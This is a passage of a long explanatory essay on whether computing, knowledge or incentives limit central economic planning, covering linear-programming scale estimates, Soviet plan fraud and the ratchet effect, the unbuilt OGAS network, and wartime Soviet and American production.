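In *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, Shalizi (2012) answered that Cockshott had solved an easier problem. In the tractor example, the fast method calculates that a plan for 150 tractors and 200 lorries needs 1,000 tonnes of steel and 900 worker-weeks. It doesn't show whether another mix would be worth more. It also can't choose between the two lorry designs, because it assumes one fixed recipe for each product. Telling planners to use the most efficient recipe doesn't help, because efficiency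 depends on the value of steel relative to labour, which is part of what the linear program has to calculate.

Shalizi had read Cockshott's 1990 paper but not the 1993 book, and he acknowledged that some of Cockshott's later papers state the full problem. His distinction is still correct. He added that the adding-up is at best one step, and that a planner would have to repeat it "many, many times". He meant this as a criticism, but it also fairly describes how the largest linear programs are solved today.

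### What became of the thousand years

The formula behind this estimate can greatly overstate the computing needed. With 12 million variables and as many constraints, (m + n)^(3/2) × n² comes to about 1.7 × 10²⁵ steps, which would take more than five million years at 100 billion steps a second. Shalizi's desktop solved problems of this size in minutes. The formula gives an upper limit for the worst possible problem, and real ones are usually far easier, largely because nearly all the a's are zero (a lorry, for example, contains no flour). Since the formula is so far off at 12 million variables, it is a poor guide to the computing needed for 12 billion.

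Even the worst case has improved since 2012. Cohen, Lee and Song (2018), in *Solving Linear Programs in the Current Matrix Multiplication Time*, brought the cost of a linear program close to that of multiplying two n × n tables of numbers, which then had an exponent of about 2.37. Then in 2026 OpenAI proved that the exponent for multiplication is at most 9/4, and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) gave an explicit algorithm that achieves it. Whether linear programming keeps pace at 9/4 depends on further details of the method. If Shalizi's one-second start stays the same, the exponent makes an enormous difference:

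| Steps grow in proportion to | A thousandfold larger problem takes | Time from a one-second start |
|---|---|---|
| n^3.5 | 32 billion times as long | 1,000 years |
| n^2.4 | 16 million times as long | 6 months |
| n^2.25 | 5.6 million times as long | 65 days |
| n² | 1 million times as long | 12 days |
| n | 1,000 times as long | 17 minutes |

Neither six months nor a thousand years is a forecast. An exponent describes how the work grows as the problem gets larger, and the one-second starting time comes from a practical program that doesn't use these theoretical algorithms. A full table with 12 billion rows and columns would also take up more than a billion terabytes.

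Practical progress has come from first-order methods, which never build such a table. The main one, the primal-dual hybrid gradient method, keeps a trial plan and a trial set of shadow prices. In each round, it raises the output of products worth more than their inputs at the trial prices and cuts the output of those worth less. It then raises the price of any resource the plan overuses and lowers the price of any it underuses.

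Suppose the method starts with steel at 3 and labour at 1 in the tractor example. A tractor's inputs then cost 14 against a value of 10, and a lorry's cost 9 against 7, so the method cuts both outputs. Once steel is left over, its price starts to fall. The method repeats these steps until the prices settle at 2 and 1, with a correction in each round to keep the plan and the prices from cycling endlessly. This is very close to what Lange's board was supposed to do in the 1930s. The computer still works by trial and error, but it can correct a wrong price in a fraction of a second, whereas the board would have wasted a month's steel first.

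Applegate, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *PDLP*, tried an improved version on eleven very large problems. One machine solved eight of them to within 1 per cent of the best value in under six days each. A leading commercial interior-point program, which is designed to give much more exact answers, solved three and ran out of memory on the rest. The method also suits graphics processors, the chips used to train AI systems, because each round is mostly simple multiplications that thousands of small processors can do at once. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *D-PDLP*, spread the work over several graphics processors.

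In *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale*, Deza, Dey and Van Hentenryck (2026) then removed the need for any single machine to hold the whole problem while solving it. Eight processors solved the largest of the eleven problems, with 1.185 billion variables, in 9.9 minutes, compared with 21 hours for the earlier published run on different hardware. Their biggest run had 13.6 billion variables, more than Shalizi's thousand-year plan, and took 32 minutes on 76 processors, most of them several years old.

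That run solved a much simpler problem than planning a national economy. The problem was an invented one about shipping 34 commodities, each of which could go from any of 20,000 factories to any of 20,000 warehouses, and nearly all the variables represented these routes. It had only about 2 million constraints, while a plan for 12 million products in 1,000 places would need billions. Deza and colleagues ran it once, and the 32 minutes don't include preparing the data.

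The number of variables is also a poor measure of difficulty. The biggest run took 4,600 rounds. Another of the eleven problems, inferring the positions of heat sources from temperature readings, has only 32 million variables but took 935,040 rounds and eight hours. A harder version of the same size remained unsolved. Rothberg (2026), in *Empirical Asymptotic Runtime Analysis of Linear Programming Algorithms*, found something similar in six industrial applications, including airline fleets and power generation. Within one application, a simple formula usually predicted the running time from problem size, but the rate at which that time grew could differ widely between algorithms.

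These figures allow a rough estimate of how long Shalizi's plan would take to compute. With 20 inputs per product, it would have about 240 billion non-zero entries, six times as many as Deza and colleagues' biggest run. A cluster with enough memory and the same speed per entry would take about three hours if the plan needed 4,600 rounds, and nearly four weeks if it needed 935,040. This leaves out the extra traffic between processors that billions of constraints would cause. That traffic can cancel out the benefit of adding processors, as in one of Deza and colleagues' tests, where four processors were slightly slower than one.

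Twelve billion variables may also be too few. If any of the 1,000 places can ship any product to any other, the plan has about 12 trillion possible shipments. Even if the number of rounds stayed the same, it would need a thousand times as many processors or a thousand times as long. Planners could leave out most of these routes, since goods such as bricks rarely need to come from across the country. A single plan of Shalizi's size therefore now looks likely to take hours or weeks rather than centuries, though there is a real chance that an awkward structure would make it much slower.

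The faster methods are less accurate. On a benchmark of 43 modest problems that Rothberg cites, the typical worst violation of a constraint was about 10⁻¹⁰ for the simplex method, which moves from corner to corner, and about 10⁻⁴ for the hybrid gradient method. An error of one part in ten thousand can matter, even though it is probably smaller than the errors in a ministry's data about its factories. Applegate and colleagues describe a model of the Irish electricity grid on which a different first-order program stopped after 40 seconds at about that tolerance, with a total cost more than 13 per cent away from the true one. With a much tighter tolerance, it did not finish within an hour.

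### Fixed costs, and plans that are good enough

All of this assumes that production is linear, but much production is not. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew, a runway and most of its fuel even if the plane is nearly empty. An assembly line costs a great deal before the first lorry comes off it. In both cases, each extra passenger or lorry lowers the average cost, which economists call increasing returns.

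In the tractor example, suppose the region must spend 450 worker-weeks building an assembly line before it can make any lorries. Without lorries, it can make 250 tractors, worth 2,500, with 400 worker-weeks left over. If it builds the line, only 450 worker-weeks remain for production. Its most valuable output is then 225 tractors, worth 2,250, so it should not build the line.

The shadow prices would mislead a planner here. In the plan with 250 tractors, steel has a shadow price of 2.5 and labour, which is in surplus, has a price of zero, so a lorry seems to cost 5 and is worth 7. Those prices are right for small changes, but nobody can build a small part of an assembly line. The planner has to work out the plan with and without the line and compare the totals. With 2 such decisions there are 4 combinations to compare, and with 300 there are more combinations than atoms in the observable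 universe.

No known method solves every problem of this kind quickly, and Shalizi thought this was bad news for planners. In practice, firms solve many such problems well enough. Rothberg notes that most of the linear programs he studied are simplified versions of problems with yes-or-no choices. Software can first solve the simplified version, which allows half an assembly line. The result is an upper limit on what any real plan could achieve. If the software finds a real plan within 1 per cent of that limit, it can stop without checking the other combinations. Sometimes it finds no such plan in time, but it can still report the gap between its best plan and the limit.

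Increasing returns cause trouble for markets as well. They tend to produce monopolies, and an early lead can keep an inferior product in place. So a planner who misses the best plan may still do better than a market with the same fixed costs.

A planner could also accept the first plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. Shalizi suspected that this would be no easier, because a planner who could always find a plan above a given value could keep raising that value until they reached the best plan. His argument works well for targets close to the best plan, but much less well for a planner who only wants to improve on last year, because they can start from last year's plan and accept any improvement. His point that a rougher answer saves little time also applies much more to interior-point methods than to first-order ones, as the Irish grid shows.

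Starting from the previous solution makes it easier to solve the equations continuously, as Hayek complained planners would have to do. After a small change in the data, the simplex method can often update the old solution quickly. Gosplan also started from the previous year's allocation, but it had no way to work out how each change would affect everything else.

### What every solver takes as given

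Every method so far starts from the v's, the a's and the r's. For Shalizi's plan, these are 12 billion values, hundreds of billions of input requirements, and a figure for every stock and machine. Deza and colleagues could fill a problem of this size because a short program generated the numbers. Rothberg had a language model write the generators for his test problems. He says he could judge fairly easily whether a problem's model had the right structure, but found it much harder to tell whether the data were realistic.

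The v's are partly a political matter. For every product and place, somebody has to decide what one more unit is worth in terms of other goods, such as how many towels are worth one more nappy. A firm can use profit as its measure because it takes most prices from outside, but the planners of a whole economy set the prices themselves. Kantorovich avoided the question by fixing the proportions of the final goods and maximising the number of complete sets, but somebody still has to choose those proportions. A planner with a single narrow aim would find the v's much easier to set, but it would still need the a's and the r's.

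More computing does not correct errors in the a's, the amounts of each input a product needs. If a tractor really takes 5 tonnes of steel instead of 4, the plan for 150 tractors and 200 lorries is 150 tonnes short, however precisely the computer solved it. Planners can use methods that allow for random errors and do well on average, but Shalizi saw no good mathematical remedy for managers misstating their needs on purpose.

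People on opposite sides of the debate now agree on much of this. Samothrakis, who favours planning, accepts that the objection about what a planner can know is "still very valid", although he thinks it matters little for basic needs such as food and electricity. Megger, who follows the Austrians, accepts that an algorithm could work out which sets of goods a country can make from known resources and techniques. But he argues that even a complete list of physical things would not be a list of economic goods, because what a thing is good for depends on what its user wants to do with it, as when one person uses a computer for work and another uses the same computer for play. This argument gives more reason to doubt that anyone can write down all the v's than to doubt the a's, since the steel in a tractor is the same whatever its driver wants.

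A simulation from June 2026 shows how much depends on who receives the data. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compared a planner with two markets in artificial economies of 150 sectors and 140 firms. Each was scored by a loss, where lower is better, that combined eleven factors, including unmet demand, inequality and pollution. Over ten economies, the mean loss was 0.10 for the planner, 0.31 for an ordinary market, and 0.27 for a market with smoother prices and more protection against shortages.

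Fernández Salguero himself warns against reading this as evidence for planning. The planner saw demand with an average error of about 3 per cent, but it was given the whole production matrix (the table of a's) and every sector's capacity. The firms never used the matrix and did not have to buy their inputs. In a sample economy, 61 of the 150 sectors had no firm, and no firm could enter them. Scattering 140 firms at random over 150 sectors leaves about 59 empty on average, so this sample was typical. The planner also won in all 100 further economies, but each had the same built-in handicap for the market.

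He suggests that a fairer test would give each household and firm only the facts it could observe. The planner would have to work from their reports, audits and out-of-date totals, while firms would work from their own sales and the prices they faced.

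## Did Soviet plans fail for want of computing, knowledge or honest reports?

Fernández Salguero's fairer test is close to what Soviet planners faced for sixty years. They had all three problems at once, which makes the causes of failure hard to separate, but each problem should have left different traces. If the plans failed for lack of computing, they should have improved when planners could calculate faster from the same data. If dishonesty was the cause, the archives should show people hiding facts they had, and their behaviour should have changed when the rewards did. The knowledge problem is the hardest to demonstrate, since ignorance leaves fewer records than fraud. The best evidence for it would be plans that went wrong even though everyone had reported truthfully.

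### Mathematics and computers in real plans

Kantorovich came to linear programming by working out how to share several kinds of timber among peeling machines that made plywood. About ten years after solving that problem, he and the geometer Viktor Zalgaller used similar mathematics to cut sheet metal with less waste at the Egorov railway-carriage works in Leningrad. The method worked, but according to a story that Soviet mathematicians told afterwards, the works got into trouble because it had too little scrap left to meet its target for scrap deliveries. The story is second-hand, but some better-documented attempts ran into similar trouble.

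In the late 1960s, a group of economists and computer scientists used linear programming to decide which steel mill should make which products. They made modest gains, according to *Optimizing things in the USSR*. In the cement industry, their model's plan included closing plants that were inefficient or too far from their customers, but officials kept the plants open for political reasons. The group also had to use values that administrators had set with little regard for scarcity, so even a perfect solution could be the wrong plan. One researcher complained that he spent 90 per cent of his time cleaning data and only 10 per cent modelling.

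Faster calculation improved some real plans, at least within a single industry, but it is much harder to show that it improved the plan for the whole economy. The government ordered Gosplan to set up a computer centre in October 1959, and ten years later about a thousand people worked there. They calculated balances, in physical units, that linked the branches of industry, and from 1975 they ran the calculations for all the state plans on computers. Gosplan also wanted an Automated System of Planning Calculations (ASPR, from its Russian initials) to handle short-, medium- and long-term planning together, but it never completed the system.

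Researchers disagree about why Soviet plans failed. According to P2P Foundation's *Economic Cybernetics for Socialism*, the political scientist David Holloway reported in the 1970s that Soviet researchers had come to see that a central computer would need far more processing power than anybody could build. *The Failure of Automated System of Planning Calculations (ASPC)* (2022) instead blames Gosplan's theory and method, and raises the question of whether a different approach could have worked on the same machines. Both explanations may be partly right. The machines were too weak to find the best plan in full detail, but Gosplan could have used them for more than speeding up its existing calculations.

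Factories provide better evidence because observers could see what changed after a computer arrived. The CIA's *Enterprise-Level Computing in the Soviet Economy* (1987), written by an outside contractor from mostly Soviet publications, covers two decades of attempts to computerise management. The Soviet Union expected to spend 24.5 billion roubles on computing between 1966 and 1985. By the end of that period, only 8.4 per cent of its roughly 44,000 industrial enterprises had a computerised management system, although about a third of those with more than 500 employees did. Most of these systems did bookkeeping and changed little about how managers ran the factory.

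The television plant at L'vov had one of the country's best computer systems, designed to schedule supplies to the minute. But the supply authorities planned deliveries only to within three or four months, so the plant lost almost as much working time as before. At the Barnaul radio factory, managers supported their requests for materials with accurate computer reports, and the ministry cut the requests anyway. Ministries sometimes insisted on plans that a computer had shown to be impossible. They had a reason to distrust the printouts, because accepting every computerised request would have encouraged factories to pad their data.

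Soviet hardware was certainly bad. The most common mainframes broke down about once a week, and producers serviced only a minority of the machines they sold. But by the mid-1980s, according to the CIA report, hardware and software were no longer users' main complaints. Cosmos Institute's essay *AI won’t fix central planning* claims that processing power was never the fundamental obstacle. That claim is too strong for the 1960s, when planners could not have computed a detailed plan even from perfect data, but it fits the factories of the 1980s much better.

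### The network that the ministries did not build

Data still had to travel through layers of offices between the factory systems and Gosplan's centre. In January 1959 Anatoly Kitov, a military computer scientist, wrote to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev to propose linking the country's main computers in one network for managing the economy. The mathematician Viktor Glushkov took up the idea in 1962, when he became director of the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, and worked on it until his death in 1982. His project became known as OGAS, the All-State Automated System of Management.

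Glushkov's design would have connected a centre in Moscow to regional centres, and these to as many as 20,000 local ones, according to P2P Foundation's *OGAS*. The CIA report cites later Soviet estimates that the network would need 200 regional centres, 2,500 centres for branches of industry and 22,000 others. If the network had worked, a stock count in Omsk could have reached Moscow the same day. It would therefore have helped with dispersion and delay, two parts of the knowledge problem, as well as with computing.

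Estimates of the unified network's cost differ. Glushkov later recalled a figure of about 20 billion roubles over fifteen years. The Cosmos Institute essay gives the equivalent of over a trillion dollars today, without a source, and says the price put the leadership off. Cost surely mattered, but Glushkov's figure is less than the 24.5 billion roubles the state expected to spend on computing anyway. The leadership was willing to buy many computers, so its refusal to pay for a unified network needs another explanation.

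In 1963 the party and government approved plans for a state network of computer centres. Designers worked on it from 1964 to 1966 and found that the hardware they needed didn't exist. Gosplan and the Central Statistical Administration each wanted to run it, but other agencies thought both had interests too narrow to serve everyone. When Glushkov took his full proposal to the Politburo in October 1970, the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, opposed it, and the Politburo settled for something much smaller. OGAS remained an official goal, which a party congress endorsed in 1971, while the ministries kept building their own systems. In 1987 relatively few factory computers were connected directly to a ministry or regional network.

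Gerovitch's *InterNyet* (2008) traces how officials circulated, debated and revised these proposals. The media historian Benjamin Peters blames unregulated competition among self-interested Soviet institutions and bureaucrats, which he contrasts with the cooperation among the Americans who built the early internet. The economic historian Alexey Safronov's archival study, *Bureaucratic and Technological Limitations of Computerization of Planning in the USSR* (2022), rejects the common view that bureaucrats opposed computerised planning as such. Safronov found that the equipment was weak and that planners struggled to turn their own work into algorithms. But he concludes that the main obstacle was "the lack of command in the command economy", as every agency reinterpreted the project to suit itself and tried to lead it.

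Peters and Safronov disagree less than they seem to. In both accounts, top officials also had incentives that kept them from building OGAS, a tool for the planning they were supposed to do. Because nobody built it, its failure shows little about what it would have achieved. Its reports would have arrived sooner, but the managers entering the data would have had the same bonuses to protect.

### Why a good year was bad news

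Those bonuses depended on meeting the plan. *Forging Success* (Harrison 2010) cites earlier research showing that a director who missed a monthly target by one percentage point lost a bonus worth 20 to 50 per cent of basic salary. But planners usually based each year's target on the previous year's result. Good results therefore raised the next target, and poor ones rarely lowered it by as much. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

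Suppose a hypothetical factory can make 110 machines a year and has a target of 100. Its director gets 3,000 roubles for meeting the target and 100 roubles for each extra machine. The ministry sets next year's target at this year's output plus 3.

| | Director makes all he can | Director holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 target | 100 | 100 |
| Year 1 output | 110 | 101 |
| Year 1 bonus (roubles) | 4,000 | 3,100 |
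| Year 2 target | 113 | 104 |
| Year 2 output | 110 | 105 |
| Year 2 bonus (roubles) | 0 | 3,100 |
| Bonus over two years | 4,000 | 6,200 |
| Output over two years | 220 | 206 |

By holding back, the director earns 2,200 roubles more and the country gets 14 fewer machines. He can honestly report the 101 machines he made, and an auditor who counts them will find nothing wrong, but the ministry will still have a false idea of what the factory can produce.

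The American economist Leonid Hurwicz stated this kind of problem in general terms in 1972. He called a set of rules "incentive compatible" if each person does best by telling the truth and doing what the rules ask. A planner can't check everything he is told, so he needs rules with this property to get honest reports.

The Soviet government came close to such a rule in 1971, when it introduced a bonus scheme that the American economist Martin Weitzman later analysed. Managers could promise to beat their provisional target. In the example, suppose the director receives 3,000 roubles plus 200 for every machine he promises above 100. He gets another 100 for each machine he makes beyond his promise and loses 300 for each one he falls short. If he can make 110 machines, he earns most by promising 110. He would earn 5,000 roubles with that promise, compared with 4,100 if he promised 101 and 4,500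 if he promised 115.

Honest reporting pays the manager best within a single year. But if the ministry again sets the next provisional target at this year's output plus 3, each extra machine earns him 200 roubles now and costs him 200 roubles next year. He gains nothing by revealing what the factory can do, and if the extra machines take any effort, he is worse off. The ministry could fix this by promising never to use what it learns, but it wanted the truth in order to plan with it.

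Managers also had little reason to economise. The Hungarian economist János Kornai described socialist firms as having a "soft budget constraint": they could spend more than they earned because the state would cover the loss. Suppose a factory can use another tonne of steel to make goods worth 60 roubles, and the steel costs 100. A firm that has to cover its own losses will refuse the steel, but one that expects the ministry to make up the missing 40 roubles will take it, and will ask for another tonne in case next month's delivery fails. P2P Foundation's *Soviet Central Planning* notes that there was no bankruptcy to eliminate such producers. Soft budgets also limit what Gosplan could have gained from better prices, since a correct shadow price restrains only a buyer who has to pay it.

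Targets distorted output even when nobody hid capacity. Khrushchev complained in 1959 that factories made chandeliers as heavy as possible because the plan counted tonnes. The chandeliers are good evidence of the incentive problem, because the product changed to suit the measure. The thick steel tubes are another example. In both cases the reports could have been accurate, so honest reporting alone would not have helped.

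### Fraud in the court and party files

Many reports were false. Russians called the fictional output that managers added to their plan reports *pripiski*. Before the archives opened, most of what Western scholars knew about this practice came from emigrants, who generally said that small lies were normal and large ones were rare and dangerous.

Harrison tested this against two sets of secret files. One contains summaries of 59 of the 160 trials that followed a July 1946 government decree against false reporting. The other contains 88 substantiated cases that the Communist Party's own inspectors investigated between 1943 and 1962. Where he could measure the fraud as a share of the plan, it averaged 25 per cent in the trials and 22 per cent in the party cases, far more than rounding up would explain. But these averages cover only managers who were caught in cases serious enough to reach the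 files, so they do not mean that a quarter of Soviet output was fictional.

The most common trick in wartime industry was to count next month's output towards this month's plan. Tank factory no. 255 in Chelyabinsk told Moscow on 31 August 1943 that it had met its August plan, but finished the August tanks on 15 September. At the end of September, 44 per cent of that month's quota was unfinished. The local party secretary helped to conceal the shortfall and told the director to make it up by 5 October. On 2 October the factory reported 100.3 per cent fulfilment, and it finished the September tanks on 15 October. The scheme failed after the minister awarded the factory third prize in a national competition, probably because the workers knew the factory had not earned a prize and began to complain.

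Other frauds involved goods that never existed. In 1960 officials in the Ovruch district of Ukraine gave collective farms receipts for 2,000 tons of potatoes, to be delivered in spring, and paid them 340 roubles a ton. In spring the farms had no potatoes to deliver, so they bought them back on paper at the retail price of 700 roubles a ton. On the books, the farms had met the plan and the procurement office had made a purchase and a sale. The farms lost 720,000 roubles, and the workers in eastern Ukraine for whom the potatoes were meant never received them.

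A customer usually knows when goods haven't arrived, so these schemes needed the buyer's help. In a market, the buyer can refuse to pay and go elsewhere, but a Soviet buyer often had no other supplier and would need the same one's goodwill next month. Local party officials were supposed to act as a check, but they also gained when local factories and farms appeared to meet their plans. In Chelyabinsk in 1960, city leaders accepted 36 apartment blocks as finished although they lacked floors, plaster, water and heating, and some had no roofs.

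The party files contain fewer than five cases of fraud a year in a country with tens of thousands of enterprises. Harrison argues that only a tiny fraction of petty fraud reached the files. He bases this on the ratio of minor to serious misconduct in surveys of scientists, 34 per cent of whom admitted to minor malpractice and 2 per cent to fabricating data. Scientists are a weak guide to Soviet directors, but the emigrants' accounts also support the view that small lies were widespread.

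In the 1950s Alec Nove proposed a "law of equal cheating", which held that if managers exaggerate by the same amount each year, the reported level of output is wrong but its growth rate is about right. The fraud cases in Harrison's files count against this law. They peaked during the war, in 1952 and in 1960, and years with more cases also had larger ones. This suggests that fraud itself rose in those years, because a crackdown by inspectors would have picked up smaller offences. The largest wave came while Khrushchev was demanding that the country match American meat consumption within a few years. The planners' figures were therefore probably least reliable when production targets were most demanding.

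### What honest managers could not report

Even honest managers had trouble giving planners the information they needed. Soviet factories had to request metal 125 days before the start of the year, but most did not receive their customers' orders until about a month before it. Managers therefore had to guess how much steel they would need, and their guesses went into the plan as requirements. According to the CIA report, the deadline was so early partly because the planning calculations took so long. Better computing would therefore have reduced this ignorance by letting factories wait until they knew more.

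Honest reports would have helped much less with spare parts. Suppose that 1,000 farms have ten tractors each and that one gearbox in fifty fails each season. A planner with good statistics can order 200 gearboxes and be about right, but even with honest reports in August, he can't know which farms will need them in May. The solution is to keep spares near the farms and let somebody there decide where they go. Soviet plans were usually too taut to leave much in reserve. A factory whose target was set in tractors also gained little by making gearboxes for old ones.

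Quality and substitution are harder still, because users learn things that the form has no category for. A steelworks may truthfully report 500 tonnes of sheet of the right grade, and the customer may find that it cracks in his press. A foreman who has run out of 8-millimetre sheet may know that 10-millimetre sheet will do for one bracket and ruin another. Planners in Moscow could have asked for such facts one at a time, but their norms recorded one standard input for each product, and someone would have had to think of the question first. Factory databases were often substantially wrong even about something as simple as the stock on the shelves.

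New products had no norms, past sales or settled price, so even a cooperative factory had little to report about them. But slow innovation on its own is poor evidence for the knowledge problem, because managers had good reasons to avoid new products even when they knew exactly what to make. In the early 1960s, the usual profit margin was around 5 per cent on new Soviet products and often 15 per cent or more on old ones. Changing production also put the monthly target at risk.

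The work of the *tolkachi*, or "pushers", shows most clearly what the planners were missing. Factories sent these agents out to get supplies that were in the plan but had not arrived, or that the plan had left out. They haggled directly with each other, swapping materials their own factories had been allocated but did not need. To do this, a tolkach had to know which factory had spare copper that week, which railway yard was holding up a wagon, what the storekeeper wanted in return and which substitute his own engineers would accept. Gosplan's balances included none of this information, and much of it would have been out of date by the time a report reached Moscow.

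Some of this knowledge was secret only because of the ratchet and the soft budget, so the tolkachi don't prove that all of it was beyond a planner's reach. Factories hoarded copper because they could, and hid it because the ministry would have taken it. If managers had been honest, a list of surplus stocks would have replaced part of a tolkach's job. Capitalist firms employ purchasing agents too, so planned economies are not alone in needing people to chase deliveries. But honest factories would still have needed people who knew which substitute would do and what had gone wrong that morning.

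### The slowdown after 1970

By American estimates, Soviet output grew by about 5 per cent a year in the late 1960s but only about 2 per cent a year in the early 1980s. Planners had also lied to each other, guessed and miscalculated in the 1950s, when growth was fast, so these problems cannot by themselves explain the slowdown.

The Soviet article *How to Plan and Evaluate the Work of Computer Centers* reports that the country's computing capacity more than quadrupled under the Tenth Five-Year Plan (1976–1980) compared with the previous plan. Economic growth still fell over the same period. This is only weak evidence against the idea that a shortage of computers was holding back the economy, since growth might have fallen further without the added capacity.

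Defence is one rival explanation. The Soviet Union devoted a much larger share of its output to the military than the United States did, though nobody knew exactly how much. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the CIA had chronically exaggerated Soviet economic performance and underestimated military spending. Both errors would make its estimates of the military's share too low. If the share was 15 per cent and the government had put half of it into civilian investment, growth would have been about 0.4 to 0.75 percentage points higher, assuming that every 100 roubles invested added between 5 and 10 roubles to yearly output. That is substantial, but well short of the 3 points by which growth fell. The calculation also leaves out the scientists and engineers whom the military took from civilian industry, whose absence may have done more harm than the lost investment.

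A second explanation is that investment brought smaller and smaller returns. If every machine needs one operator and there are 100 workers, adding ten machines to 80 raises output by an eighth, but adding ten to 100 raises it by nothing. Real economies are less rigid, but the Soviet Union had used up much of its spare farm labour by the 1970s and was still investing heavily in equipment. William Easterly and Stanley Fischer argued in 1995 that Soviet industry was unusually bad at replacing labour with capital, and that this accounts for most of the decline. They found only tentative evidence that defence had contributed.

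Natural resources were also part of the problem. In 1977 the CIA warned of stagnation and named oil production as a major factor. NATO's *The Warsaw Pact*, a paper on the outlook for the 1980s, covers raw materials, farming, transport and population trends as well as management. The economic historian Robert Allen blames the leadership for spending heavily on Siberian resources and on re-equipping old factories instead of building new ones.

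None of these accounts is really an alternative to the three planning problems. Japan and South Korea also invested enormous sums, but their investment stayed productive for much longer. If Soviet returns fell faster, somebody was choosing the wrong machines or putting them in the wrong places, and the reason could be missing facts, bad incentives or poor calculation. Growth data can't show which. At most, they are consistent with all three mattering less while the task was to move peasants into steelworks, and more once growth depended on quality and new techniques.

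### How far the causes come apart

The shortage of thin tubes shows why it is hard to divide the blame among its causes. It arose because the balances were coarse, targets were set in tonnes and planners did not know which tubes each customer lacked. A more detailed plan would have left managers less room to choose the easy product, and honest managers would still have needed customers to tell them what was missing. Removing any one cause would have reduced the shortage, so the three shares of the blame need not add up to 100 per cent.

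The evidence is strongest for incentives. Products changed to suit the targets, and the files show that people took considerable risks to conceal what they knew. The evidence for incentives is stronger partly because inspectors looked for false reports, while nobody recorded facts that no one had thought to report. The case that computing was the main limit is weakest for the 1980s, when factories with working computers still waited months for supplies and ministries ignored computer printouts. It is stronger for earlier decades, when hand calculation forced planners to lump products together and demand figures months in advance. Individual cases support the knowledge problem well, but nobody has measured how much of the loss would have remained with honest managers and fast computers.

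An AI planner might differ from Gosplan most on incentives. The ratchet, the padded requests and the fraud all depended on managers and planners wanting different things. If the systems carrying out an AI's plan shared its aims, the system running a plant that could make 110 machines would have no reason to make only 101 and would report the plant's true capacity. But the planner would still have to predict in August what customers will order in December, and work out how one farm's broken gearbox should change everyone else's plan.

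## Where did central direction work, and why?

Soviet central planning left the country short of thin steel tubes, but it also produced four times as many tanks as Germany in 1942 and put the first satellite into orbit in 1957. American officials allocated the whole country's steel during the Second World War, and Walmart's head office in Arkansas now directs thousands of shops. Anyone who thinks Hayek showed that a centre cannot direct anything large has to explain these cases.

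### Soviet war production

After Germany invaded in June 1941, the Soviet leadership had to arm soldiers faster than it was losing them. Stalin and a small State Defence Committee made the main decisions, and individual members took charge of tanks, aircraft or railways.

In 1942 Soviet factories made 24,700 tanks and self-propelled guns against Germany's 6,200, and 21,700 combat aircraft against 11,600, even though Germany had good reason to expect to produce more. Harrison (2000), in *Industrial mobilisation for World War II*, found that the two countries had about the same number of workers in industry, construction and transport. Estimates of a Soviet industrial worker's prewar output range from about 80 per cent of a German's down to 40 per cent or less.

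Harrison (1998), in *The Soviet Union*, reconstructed what happened to the rest of the economy. With output in 1940 set at 100, measured in pre-war prices, his figures give:

| | 1942 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|
| Defence industry | 369 | 498 |
| Civilian industry | 40 | 51 |
| Farming | 39 | 65 |
| Construction | 30 | 42 |
| Whole economy | 66 | 87 |

Defence rose from 17 per cent of Soviet national output in 1940 to 61 per cent in 1942. German occupation accounts for much of the fall in non-defence output, but the government also took workers, fuel, food and machines from civilian uses.

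Little of this was planned in advance. *Industry and the Economy* (Harrison 2008) describes a war economy that its managers ran by trial and error. Nobody had prepared to move factories out of the invader's path, because Soviet war plans assumed that the army would hold the frontier. On the third day of the war Stalin set up a committee to move them, and by the end of the year it had sent more than 1,500 enterprises east. One tractor factory was delivering tanks again after seven weeks, while others stood idle at the end of 1942 for lack of workers. The economy became more orderly in 1943, but Harrison considers this a result of military success and Allied aid rather than a cause of that success.

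Mass production gave Soviet industry an advantage and also made the planners' job easier. In the 1930s the government had forced arms factories to adopt mass production with interchangeable parts, and in wartime they built a few designs in very long runs. One factory made 15,000 aircraft of a single type. A design that stays the same for years needs only one set of norms, so planners who could not keep track of 10,000 kinds of steel could still supply that factory. By 1943 the average weapon cost three fifths of what it had in 1940.

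Civilians went without to supply the rest. In 1942 total consumption was half its 1940 level, and investment, net of depreciation and depleted stocks, was well below zero. On one collective farm near Moscow, eight or ten women at a time harnessed themselves to a plough. Official rations were too small to keep most people alive, so they also ate what they grew themselves or bought at farmers' markets, where prices in 1943 were ten times the pre-war level. The central authorities took grain first for soldiers and arms workers, and left everyone else to find much of their own food. Harrison thinks the effort could not have lasted more than a few months beyond the middle of the war without the victory at Stalingrad and foreign aid, which supplied about 10 per cent of the country's resources in 1943 and 1944.

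### The bomb and the satellite

In August 1945, two weeks after the destruction of Hiroshima, Stalin put Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, in charge of a Special Committee to build an atomic bomb. The chairman of Gosplan sat on the committee, which could take people and materials from any ministry without waiting for the annual plan. The physicist Igor Kurchatov directed the scientific work, and Stalin told him not to look for cheap methods. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949, years before the date the CIA had thought most likely.

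David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) cites a CIA estimate that between 330,000 and 460,000 people were working on the Soviet atomic bomb project in 1950, most of them in uranium mines. Prisoners did much of the construction. The project went ahead during the famine of 1946, which killed between 1 and 1.5 million people by Harrison's figures.

The space programme grew out of the missile programme. The armed forces paid for the rocket that launched Sputnik in October 1957, and a version of it carried Yuri Gagarin into orbit in April 1961. Sergei Korolev, the rocket's chief designer, met regularly with five other chief designers responsible for engines, guidance and other systems. They worked for different ministries but settled technical disputes among themselves, so the ministers did not have to understand them. The programme used engineers and electronics that civilian industry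 badly needed, although secrecy and artificial prices make the cost hard to estimate in roubles.

### Sharing out three metals in America

American planners had a broader aim than the Soviet space designers, because they had to supply an army, a navy, a merchant fleet, allies and civilians at once. They managed it by controlling very little directly. The War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) covered carbon and alloy steel, copper and aluminium, and allowed for adding other materials later. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Interrelated Methods Distribution Materials and Fabricated Parts* (1943), the Board allotted these metals each quarter to fourteen "claimant agencies", including the army, the navy and an office for civilian supply. The plan took partial effect in April 1943 and full effect in July.

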